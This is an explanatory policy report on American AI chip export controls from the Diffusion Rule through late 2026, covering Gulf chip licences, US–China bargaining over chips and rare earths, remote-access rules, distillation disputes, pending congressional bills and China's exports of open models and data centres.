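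CSIS also argues that the cap would have shrunk over time, from about 50,000 H100s to 21,988 of the newer B200 chips or 13,193 GB300s. This is a little misleading, because the newer chips are more powerful and the total computing power allowed stays the same. The cap would have shrunk only relative to everyone else's computing power, since it was fixed until the end of 2027 while American developers kept building.

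The Bureau meant to keep the middle group behind the frontier, so it set the allowances for validated companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought the best models would need. But the national cap still allowed enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, which the Bureau treated as the threshold of the frontier. A country could have completed such a run in about two months by putting all 49,899 chips into one cluster and running them at 40% of their rated speed, a normal figure for large training runs.

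### Control of model weights

That threshold comes from an unprecedented part of the rule, which put the weights of closed models under export control if training them took more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau would normally refuse to license the export of these weights outside the allied countries. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to such models when a foreign company trained them abroad on chips made with American technology. Customers could still use the models over the internet, because the Bureau restricted only where the weights could go.

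The Bureau was stricter with model weights than with chips because weights need to be stolen only once. Anyone with a copy can send it anywhere and more easily remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

The American controls exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since there would be little reason to steal a model inferior to one available for free. The second exemption was sensible, but it made the scope of the controls depend partly on what Chinese developers published.

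### DeepSeek's R1 and the objections to the rule

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration and five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register. R1 is an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering, and it came close to OpenAI's best comparable model in mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

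R1 cast doubt on the rule's threshold because DeepSeek had come near the frontier with about a thirtieth of the training operations at which the controls began. Developers estimate training operations by multiplying the number of parameters active at each step by the number of words and word fragments in the training data, and then by six. For V3, the model that R1 was built on, this gives 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 6, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The further training that produced R1 added comparatively little. The Bureau had called computing power a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities, but conceded that better measures might emerge.

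Both sides used R1 in the argument over rationing chips. CSIS thought that if Washington kept countries a generation behind, they could build on Chinese open-weight models instead, and China would gain a following without exporting any chips. CNAS (2025) replied that computing power was still America's most defensible advantage, despite recent gains in efficiency, and wanted to keep something like the caps for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the two countries it thought could overtake the United States. R1 weakened the case for controlling model weights more than the case for rationing chips, because a government that adopts a Chinese model still needs chips to run it, and in 2025 only the United States could export advanced chips in large quantities.

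Nvidia opposed the rule (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025). Oracle executive Ken Glueck attacked it in three blog posts between December 2024 and February 2025. SemiAnalysis (2025) saw large American cloud companies as the main users of the validation scheme, but Microsoft also complained, arguing that limits on the middle group would drive customers towards China. The European Commission objected to dividing the EU into two classes. Anthropic was an exception among American AI companies in supporting the rule.

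Defenders of the rule answered that few countries in the middle group had ever been serious contenders in AI. CSIS replied that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it was never going to win. Governments that had accepted American controls when the target was China now had reason to ask what Washington might restrict next. CSIS expected them to comply publicly while privately looking for alternatives, such as pooling resources to design simpler chips of their own.

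### Withdrawal, and a rule that stayed on the books

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department said the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with other countries. CSIS had predicted that Trump would probably keep and expand the rule because it would help him extract concessions. Washington could still seek concessions from each Gulf state separately without it, because those states still needed licences under the 2023 rule.

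The department did not complete the legal steps to repeal the Diffusion Rule, which was still in the federal code in May 2026. On 12 May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so they could face liability for sales the department had said it would ignore.

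In March 2026 the press reported on a draft replacement that would again have required American approval for AI chips sent anywhere in the world. According to Tom's Hardware, it would have offered a simpler process for shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s and required buyers of very large numbers to commit to building infrastructure in the United States. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported.

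The new rule came into force on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it restored the licence requirements from before the Diffusion Rule and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that chips there might be diverted. Gayed's investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) identifies it as the formal repeal. The new rule sets no national caps. Companies headquartered in the US can still import chips into the five added countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale, whereas a Malaysian company needs a US licence to import Nvidia's best chips. Biden's Diffusion Rule favoured American operators in much the same way.

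### Selling the whole stack

The Trump administration set out its export policy on 23 July 2025 in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) and an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The plan called for the United States to export its entire AI stack to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, so that these countries would not buy from its rivals instead. The order aimed to get other countries to adopt American technology, standards and ways of governing AI, and thereby "secure our continued technological dominance". It required the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days.

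The programme invites groups of companies to propose packages that the government will then promote. Each package has to contain five things:

- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security measures for the models and the systems around them
- applications for a particular use, such as healthcare, education or farming

The companies must name their target countries, say who will build, own and run the data centres, and list the government help they want. They must also comply with export controls, so the programme does not exempt anyone from needing a licence.

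The order provides no new funds, and buyers or private investors are expected to provide most of the money. It directs existing agencies to support the chosen packages. The Export-Import Bank can offer loans and guarantees, the Development Finance Corporation can invest or insure against political risk, and the Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes these agencies as rigid, fragmented and short of resources, and notes that China spends far more on comparable support. It also found that American attention was concentrated on a few rich autocracies, above all the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which need the financing least.

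The order lists no obligations for the buyer, but in practice a buyer accepts the conditions on the chip licences and takes a package in which American companies supply most of the parts. *Promoting the Stack*, from IAPS, another Washington think tank, explains that a country that buys only the chips can run Chinese models on them, so the package is meant to encourage it to commit to American models and applications as well. IAPS doubts that companies will like the arrangement, because they seldom build infrastructure for one particular application and may value flexible contracts more than government help.

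The programme has moved slowly. The Commerce Department announced its launch on 21 October 2025, then asked for comments on how it should work. It launched the programme again on 16 March 2026, three days after withdrawing the draft chip rule. Fudan University, in Shanghai, treats the programme and the draft rule as separate, parallel policies because different parts of the department were responsible for them. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* describes the next step as a "menu" of priority packages to offer to allies and partners. Inclusion on the menu is an endorsement, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone abroad will buy the package.

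The big deals of the period were made outside the programme. Washington negotiated the Gulf agreements before the executive order, and the UK technology deal of September 2025 was also separate. In Kuala Lumpur that October, Trump announced trade agreements and frameworks with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam, but these aimed mostly at securing minerals, according to Mintz (2025). The Gulf is therefore a better place than the programme to look for the new policy's results.

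### The UAE and Saudi chip agreements

Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE the same week his officials dropped the Diffusion Rule. Saudi Arabia had just created Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, and Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain with 18,000 GB300s, followed by several hundred thousand chips over five years. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus that G42 would build. OpenAI and Oracle were to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, starting with 200 megawatts in 2026.

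| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or reported plans | up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | 18,000 GB300s at first; by November 2025, up to 600,000 Nvidia chips |
| Licences announced by November 2025 | up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, plus separate licences for Microsoft and other American companies | up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |

The licences cover far fewer chips than the plans call for. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the full Abu Dhabi campus could run about 2.5 million GB300s, whereas 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts. US law keeps export licences confidential, so outsiders rely on what companies disclose, and companies disclose little about deliveries. Microsoft, which is more open than most, said in November 2025 that it had already installed the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden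 administration, and had permission to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. If Microsoft used the Bureau's measure, the two amounts total about 410 million units, around half of one national cap under the Diffusion Rule.

The licences were also less of a break with Biden's policy than the announcements suggest. A GB300 scores about 60,000 on the Bureau's measure, so 35,000 of them come to 2.1 billion units, well over twice the national cap. But the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a validated company 1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.7 billion in the second. If G42 had passed the security checks, it could have had about as many chips on about the same schedule. Under the reported plans, however, G42's share alone would have been 100,000 chips a year, or 6 billion units, which is more than the rule would have let it hold at the end of 2027.

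The security terms are mostly unpublished. The UAE agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent chips from being diverted. The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements, and that it would monitor their compliance. American companies were to operate much of the Abu Dhabi campus and receive most of the chips. Only the governments and companies involved can judge whether the terms of the Gulf licences are sufficient, whereas outsiders could assess the Diffusion Rule's requirements for validated companies because those were public.

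The UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. The Commerce Department held back licences for months after the May announcement. According to press reports, it approved the first ones in October, only after the UAE had firm plans for investments of equal value in the United States.

### What the Gulf states can ask for in return

The Gulf states have money and energy, both of which American AI companies need. In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion, which it later raised to nearly $1 trillion. These totals are hard to take literally, since the Emirati figure is $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's economic output. Smaller investments have had more effect. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, owns shares in OpenAI and xAI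 and was one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme in the United States. This gives some American companies a stake in good relations with Abu Dhabi, and they have lobbied for exports.

Energy gives Gulf governments less leverage than their plans imply. American developers may wait years for a grid connection, so a government that can supply gigawatts quickly has bargaining power. In early 2025 CSIS counted plans for 5 gigawatts from G42 and its data centre company Khazna, and 3 gigawatts from Google in Saudi Arabia. But construction had yet to start on most of the large Gulf projects, and Khazna's near-term plans came to 406 megawatts.

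*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that public wealth gives the two states unusual room for autonomy. In the model, a government divides a budget between data, computing power, models and the adaptation of AI to local values. More spending buys more computing power, with diminishing returns, so a rich government does well. But the model has no term for foreign licensing, which held up the Gulf projects in 2025 even though G42 could afford far more chips than the Commerce Department let it buy.

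Neither country had a comparable second supplier. Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. The two countries could bargain over timing, price and who would operate the data centres, but they could not credibly threaten to buy several hundred thousand chips elsewhere.

### Influence gained and control given up

Lu and Winter-Levy make the fullest case that exports bring influence. Customers who leave an established cloud provider have to replace equipment, rewrite software and retrain staff, so the first supplier tends to keep them. It also sees how they use the technology and can cut off their access. Lu and Winter-Levy would therefore concentrate on cloud services and models and ask for narrow commitments in return, such as removing Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems.

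G42 made that kind of concession. American officials and members of Congress had long suspected it of ties to China. By early 2024 it had sold its Chinese investments and begun removing Huawei hardware from its systems, and that April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The offer of F-35 fighters had not won a similar concession from the UAE, which suspended talks on buying them in 2021, partly because Washington wanted Huawei out of the country's telephone networks. G42's case meets the first test of a sphere of influence, since the company changed course for fear of losing its supply of advanced chips. The UAE has since joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on supply chains.

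The influence did not extend far beyond that company. Emirati telephone operators still use Huawei's networks. Humain has American chips but also uses a Chinese model, the combination that the full-stack policy was meant to prevent. American promises have also become harder to rely on. Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer quoted in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, says that existing shipments have been broadly normal but that companies cannot tell whether a country where they plan to build will still be allowed chips a year later. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the American order of June 2026 that a supplier state can withdraw access to a model within days, even from allies. That makes the threat of a cut-off more credible and gives customers more reason to keep a second supplier.

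Opponents argue that the United States can't take back the chips once they are in Abu Dhabi, so the host would keep a large cluster if relations broke down. A spy inside the building could copy a model's weights, and the loss would be permanent. The machines are also within range of other countries' weapons. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

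How serious this is depends on the size of the cluster. A cluster of 35,000 GB300s would not allow its owner to overtake American developers. It would also lose value quickly, because AI hardware doubles in performance about every two years, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by CSIS. A host that seized it would have a competitive system for perhaps one generation and then no way to replace it. Washington's leverage over the Gulf therefore comes mainly from its control over future chip orders. That leverage would be weaker against a finished campus with 2.5 million chips, since even an ageing cluster of that size could train and run very capable models for years. CNAS's proposal to keep cap-like limits on the UAE and Saudi Arabia makes most sense as a way to slow growth towards that size. The Commerce Department can do this by licensing chips in stages, as it did with the first 35,000,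 but it has published no ceiling.

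## April 2025 to December 2026: chips and minerals in US–China bargaining

While Washington was arranging chip sales to the Gulf, it was also negotiating with Beijing over which chips China could still buy. In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods. Within days, the United States had restricted chip exports to China and China had restricted mineral exports, and neither country could quickly replace the other's product. The two governments spent much of the next twenty months bargaining over these restrictions.

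### Magnets for H20s

On 4 April China's commerce ministry began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets working at high temperatures, so carmakers need them for electric motors and arms makers need them for missiles. The requirement covered exports to every country, which made it harder for American companies to buy through a third country. The ministry also processed applications slowly. In May China exported about three quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets.

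On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to fall just below the 2023 export limits. The new requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its connections to other chips, which the 2023 limits did not cover. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

In Geneva in May, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs, then accused each other of breaking the agreement. Washington complained that magnets were still not arriving and stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China. After a second meeting, in London in June, China sped up its export licences and the United States lifted the software restrictions. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license the H20 chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration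 had included the H20 in the magnet deal.

American officials had defended the chip controls on national security grounds since 2022, and now they had traded one for a supply of metal. The United States was not in a Chinese sphere of influence, but China had changed an American policy by withholding that metal. It could probably do so again for years, because new mines take a long time to open.

In August 2025 Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chips licensed for sale to China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The government never published a regulation to collect the money. Little was due anyway, since Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October.

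By then the main obstacle to H20 sales in China was the Chinese government, and Chinese companies bought few of the chips even though China had bargained for the right to buy them. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it, and in September, according to press reports, told them to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

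### The truce of October 2025

On 29 September, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by companies already on it, which brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China responded on 9 October by adding five more rare earths to its licensing system. In a much larger step, it also claimed authority over goods made abroad, in effect writing its own version of the US foreign direct product rule. From December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. The usual US threshold for foreign-made goods is 25%. Chinese officials would have decided case by case whether to grant licences for uses in advanced chips.

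Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He then met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and they agreed to a truce.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended for about a year | the extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries; port fees on Chinese ships | the rare-earth rules of 9 October; the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
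| Also conceded | halved a 20% tariff that it had imposed over the fentanyl trade | agreed to buy American soybeans |
| Kept | controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | the April licences for seven rare earths |

The terms of this exchange were fairly even, with each side mostly withdrawing threats it had made only weeks earlier. But China gained more over the whole year. It kept the licensing system it had used to win access to the H20, and it established that American export controls were open to negotiation, which the Biden administration had always refused to accept. The United States regained its supply of magnets, but only for as long as Chinese officials kept approving the licences.

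### The H200 and Beijing's limits on buying it

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but larger and faster memory, and nearly seven times the processing power of the H20. It was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line.

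The Bureau published the terms in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. It stopped presuming that it would refuse such chips and began to judge each application, provided that the chip scored below 21,000 for total processing performance and moved less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from memory. The H200 scores 15,832. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so the Bureau seems to have set the limit just above it. Exporters also had to meet several conditions:

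- Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The sales could not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers needed for similar or better chips.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment in the United States.

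The last condition also helped the government collect its 25%. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring them into the United States before sending them on. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes how this route let the government charge a tariff on them. A tariff is a tax on imports, so it avoided the constitutional objection to the 15% share.

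The Bureau's default was still to refuse chips for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A Chinese company could therefore hope to install H200s in Shanghai but not in Malaysia, where American officials would have had a better chance of inspecting them.

Beijing again discouraged purchases. It had already barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. In January 2026, according to press reports, officials ordered customs officers to turn H200s away and told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing later approved some large orders, but Nvidia did not ship its first H200s to China until August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

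Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume, but gave no reason. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) notes that the company also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. This is weaker evidence than Kress's statement that the sales had stopped, because Nvidia had also left them out in August, just before it sold the $2.4 billion.

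The sales were small relative to the argument they caused. At about $27,000 a chip, the price the press reported at the start of the year, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. Going by Epoch AI's figures on smuggling, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the H200s added 4–5%. The US government would have received about $600 million if the tariff applied to the full price. Nvidia, which had earned about $17 billion from China in the financial year to January 2025, recovered only part of its market there. Beijing got some good chips for its developers without letting Nvidia take back Huawei's customers.

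### Controls on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS confirmed the advice in 2014.

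The Bureau closed much of the gap with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. According to the Bureau's press release (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own rule, and it suggests that control of the policy had moved away from the Commerce Department, which had licensed the H200 sales.

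The Bureau still does not treat renting as an export. It regulates the chips in the data centre instead. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across the chips. That converts to:

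- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

Nvidia sells GB300s in cabinets of 72, so a Chinese customer crosses the threshold with its third cabinet. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which come to more than 32 million units. Without a license from the Bureau, a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to run a modest service or an experiment, but not enough to train a leading model.

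The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 1,000 GB300s for local customers and wants to lease 300 of them to a developer in Beijing. The 300 chips come to 18 million units, so the lease needs an American licence, even if the company bought the chips second-hand. It would still need a licence if it split the work between two sites, because the Bureau counts data centres together if they are linked to share work and data. It would also need one if it built the chips into a foreign-made server. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

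The rule has some gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a feed. It also appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because they are not exported. And it depends on what the supplier knows, so a Chinese customer may try to conceal its identity by using an intermediary, as smugglers do. Morrison Foerster also expects a dispute over whether earlier rentals were legal, because the Bureau made what the firm calls "significant but contestable assertions" on the question.

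In the same rule, the Bureau tightened its requirements for chip factories. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to show this if the Bureau has not approved the chip's designer. Closer checks could have exposed the order for a TSMC-made processor that was found in one of Huawei's AI chips.

### The dispute over distillation

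Chinese developers can also benefit from American computing power without renting chips, through distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. It pays for the answers but not for the research and training behind them. Developers routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from distilling theirs into competing ones, and neither company offers its services in China.

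OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of Chinese developers distilling its models, and suspected DeepSeek. That year DeepSeek told the journal *Nature* that it did not train R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though the web pages in its training data contained some text written by AI. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

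Anthropic is the only source for its figures, and it competes with the companies it accused. Even if the figures are right, they don't support the idea that DeepSeek reached the frontier by copying. At 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) each, a generous estimate, 150,000 exchanges would total 750 million tokens, about 0.005% of the data DeepSeek used to train V3. A small amount of very good data can still help in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason or use tools. The case against MiniMax is much more serious because it involves nearly 90 times as many exchanges. Chip controls can't prevent this kind of copying. Only a model's provider can see who is querying it, and closing accounts works only until the customer opens new ones.

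### The bills before Congress

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow and said Nvidia had never knowingly broken the rules.

Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang had resigned in November, partly over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and returned after Trump intervened. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, and that Nvidia then stopped selling to it. Huang said Nvidia had found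 no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. The Justice Department is still investigating.

On the day of the hearing the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) sets out their contents in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access.
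- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the servicing outright.

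By 8 December, the House's defense bill included the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Beijing had denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

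The AI Overwatch Act would change the bargaining more than the other two. Trump could offer China the H20 and then the H200 because only Commerce Department rules restricted them, and the department could rewrite those rules in a few weeks. If a statute forbade the sale of Blackwell chips, he could not trade them for magnets. American negotiators would have less to offer, and Beijing would have less reason to expect that withholding minerals would win it better chips.

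The Chip Security Act would help to catch smugglers by making chip tracking compulsory, but it could also give Beijing a better argument for keeping Chinese companies away from Nvidia. China's internet regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips as grounds for suspicion when it summoned Nvidia in 2025. Nvidia has already moved towards compulsory tracking, announcing on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its software for tracking processors, which the US government could use in audits.

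### How far the controls hold China back

China's shortage of computing power shows most clearly in its largest projects. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The national gap is smaller. The United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China, by Epoch AI's count of where chips ended up. But developers train a frontier model at one site or a few linked ones, so the size of the largest sites matters more for training than the national total.

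Epoch AI attributes the difference to Huawei's chips rather than to a lack of electricity. Export controls account for much but not all of it. American companies also spend far more on AI infrastructure, and some of that lead would remain even if China could buy without restrictions.

Moonshot's plans give a more direct measure, because they concern the same company with and without access to foreign chips. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The report relies on unnamed sources and describes a forecast, but it suggests that Chinese developers still need American hardware. It also suggests that the controls before November 2026 held Moonshot back much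 less than they appeared to, because the company could rent chips overseas that it was not allowed to buy.

The controls therefore slow Chinese developers, mainly by limiting the size and frequency of their training runs, but they have not kept China from producing good models. The November rule should slow developers further if the Bureau can enforce it. Any slowdown would show up in the Chinese models released in 2027.

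### How far the controls build China's chip industry

Huawei has more customers than it would have had without the controls. DeepSeek, which built its reputation on Nvidia chips, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Poor software had long been a reason to avoid Huawei's chips, but DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run the model on them, so other companies can now use what its engineers learned. However, running a model for users is easier to move to a new chip than training one.

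The events of 2025 and 2026 complicate the argument that American controls created this demand. The United States was willing to let Nvidia sell China the H20 from July 2025 and the H200 from January 2026, yet Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. For most of that period, it was Beijing that protected Huawei from competition with Nvidia. This supports IFP's argument that China would have pursued self-sufficiency in any case. It also counts against Nvidia's main argument for the sales, that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, because Beijing would not let in enough chips for that. The earlier controls still mattered, because they had persuaded Beijing that Washington could cut off any supply China came to rely on.

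Huawei does not yet have enough chips to meet the increased demand. In June 2025 Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of its output depended on foreign parts obtained earlier. TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C, the model before the 950, and found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. By Huawei's published specifications, the Ascend 950 scores about 8,000 on the Bureau's measure, which is half the H200's score and less than a seventh of the GB300's. It also scores lower than the 910C, which combines two processors and scores about 12,000.

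Huawei says that the 950 uses high-bandwidth memory of its own design, a response to the American ban of December 2024. If Chinese factories can make that memory in quantity, they will remove what may be the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Until then, Huawei can find buyers more easily because of the controls on chips, but the controls on memory and equipment limit how many it can supply.

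## 2023 to 2026: China supplies open models, data centres and loans

China cannot yet make enough AI chips for its own developers, so it has few to sell abroad. Its main AI export is models, which cost almost nothing to copy. Chinese companies also rent out computing power in other countries and build data centres for foreign governments, sometimes with loans from Chinese state banks. Lenders and cloud companies have obvious leverage over their customers, but it is less clear how a developer could gain influence from a model it has given away.

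### Models, clouds and Huawei systems

The best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models are DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Users can run the models themselves or pay the developer to do it, often cheaply. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open weights and low prices reinforce each other, because more people adopt the models, their use helps to improve them, and better models attract more people.

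The Chinese state encourages the exports. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investment funds help the leading developers survive heavy losses. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that this support contributed substantially to the models' success, along with other factors, but is not guaranteed to continue.

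Chinese cloud companies have expanded abroad more slowly. Huawei opened groups of data centres in Riyadh in 2023 and Cairo in 2024. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and that September it announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. American export rules also apply to these data centres, so Alibaba cannot legally install Nvidia's best processors in Brazil.

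Huawei wants to sell its own AI systems instead. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local company would run DeepSeek's models on 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Her ministry withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The week before the announcement, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. Malaysia did not say that the warning was the reason for the withdrawal. If it was, the United States kept a Chinese supplier out of a third country without offering anything in return.

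### What AidData counts

Poorer countries often need a loan to buy a data centre. AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, has found that the Chinese government and institutions it owns, such as state banks, have provided grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. The count excludes ordinary sales by private companies and everything China supplies to rich countries such as Saudi Arabia.

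An earlier set of Chinese AI projects abroad reached many countries but involved relatively little money. Solomon (2023), in *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China’s AI exports*, puts their combined value at nearly $4.5 billion across more than 50 countries over 18 years, or about $250 million a year. The 18-year total is about what Nvidia wrote off in 2025 when it could no longer sell the H20 in China. Parks, Escobar and colleagues (2025), in *China's Loans and Grants to Low- and Middle-Income Countries Dataset*, count over $1.2 trillion of official Chinese finance for all purposes between 2000 and 2023, so AI was well under 1% of that finance even allowing for the different periods. Most of these AI projects came before large language models, when an AI export was more likely to be a network of cameras that could recognise faces or number plates.

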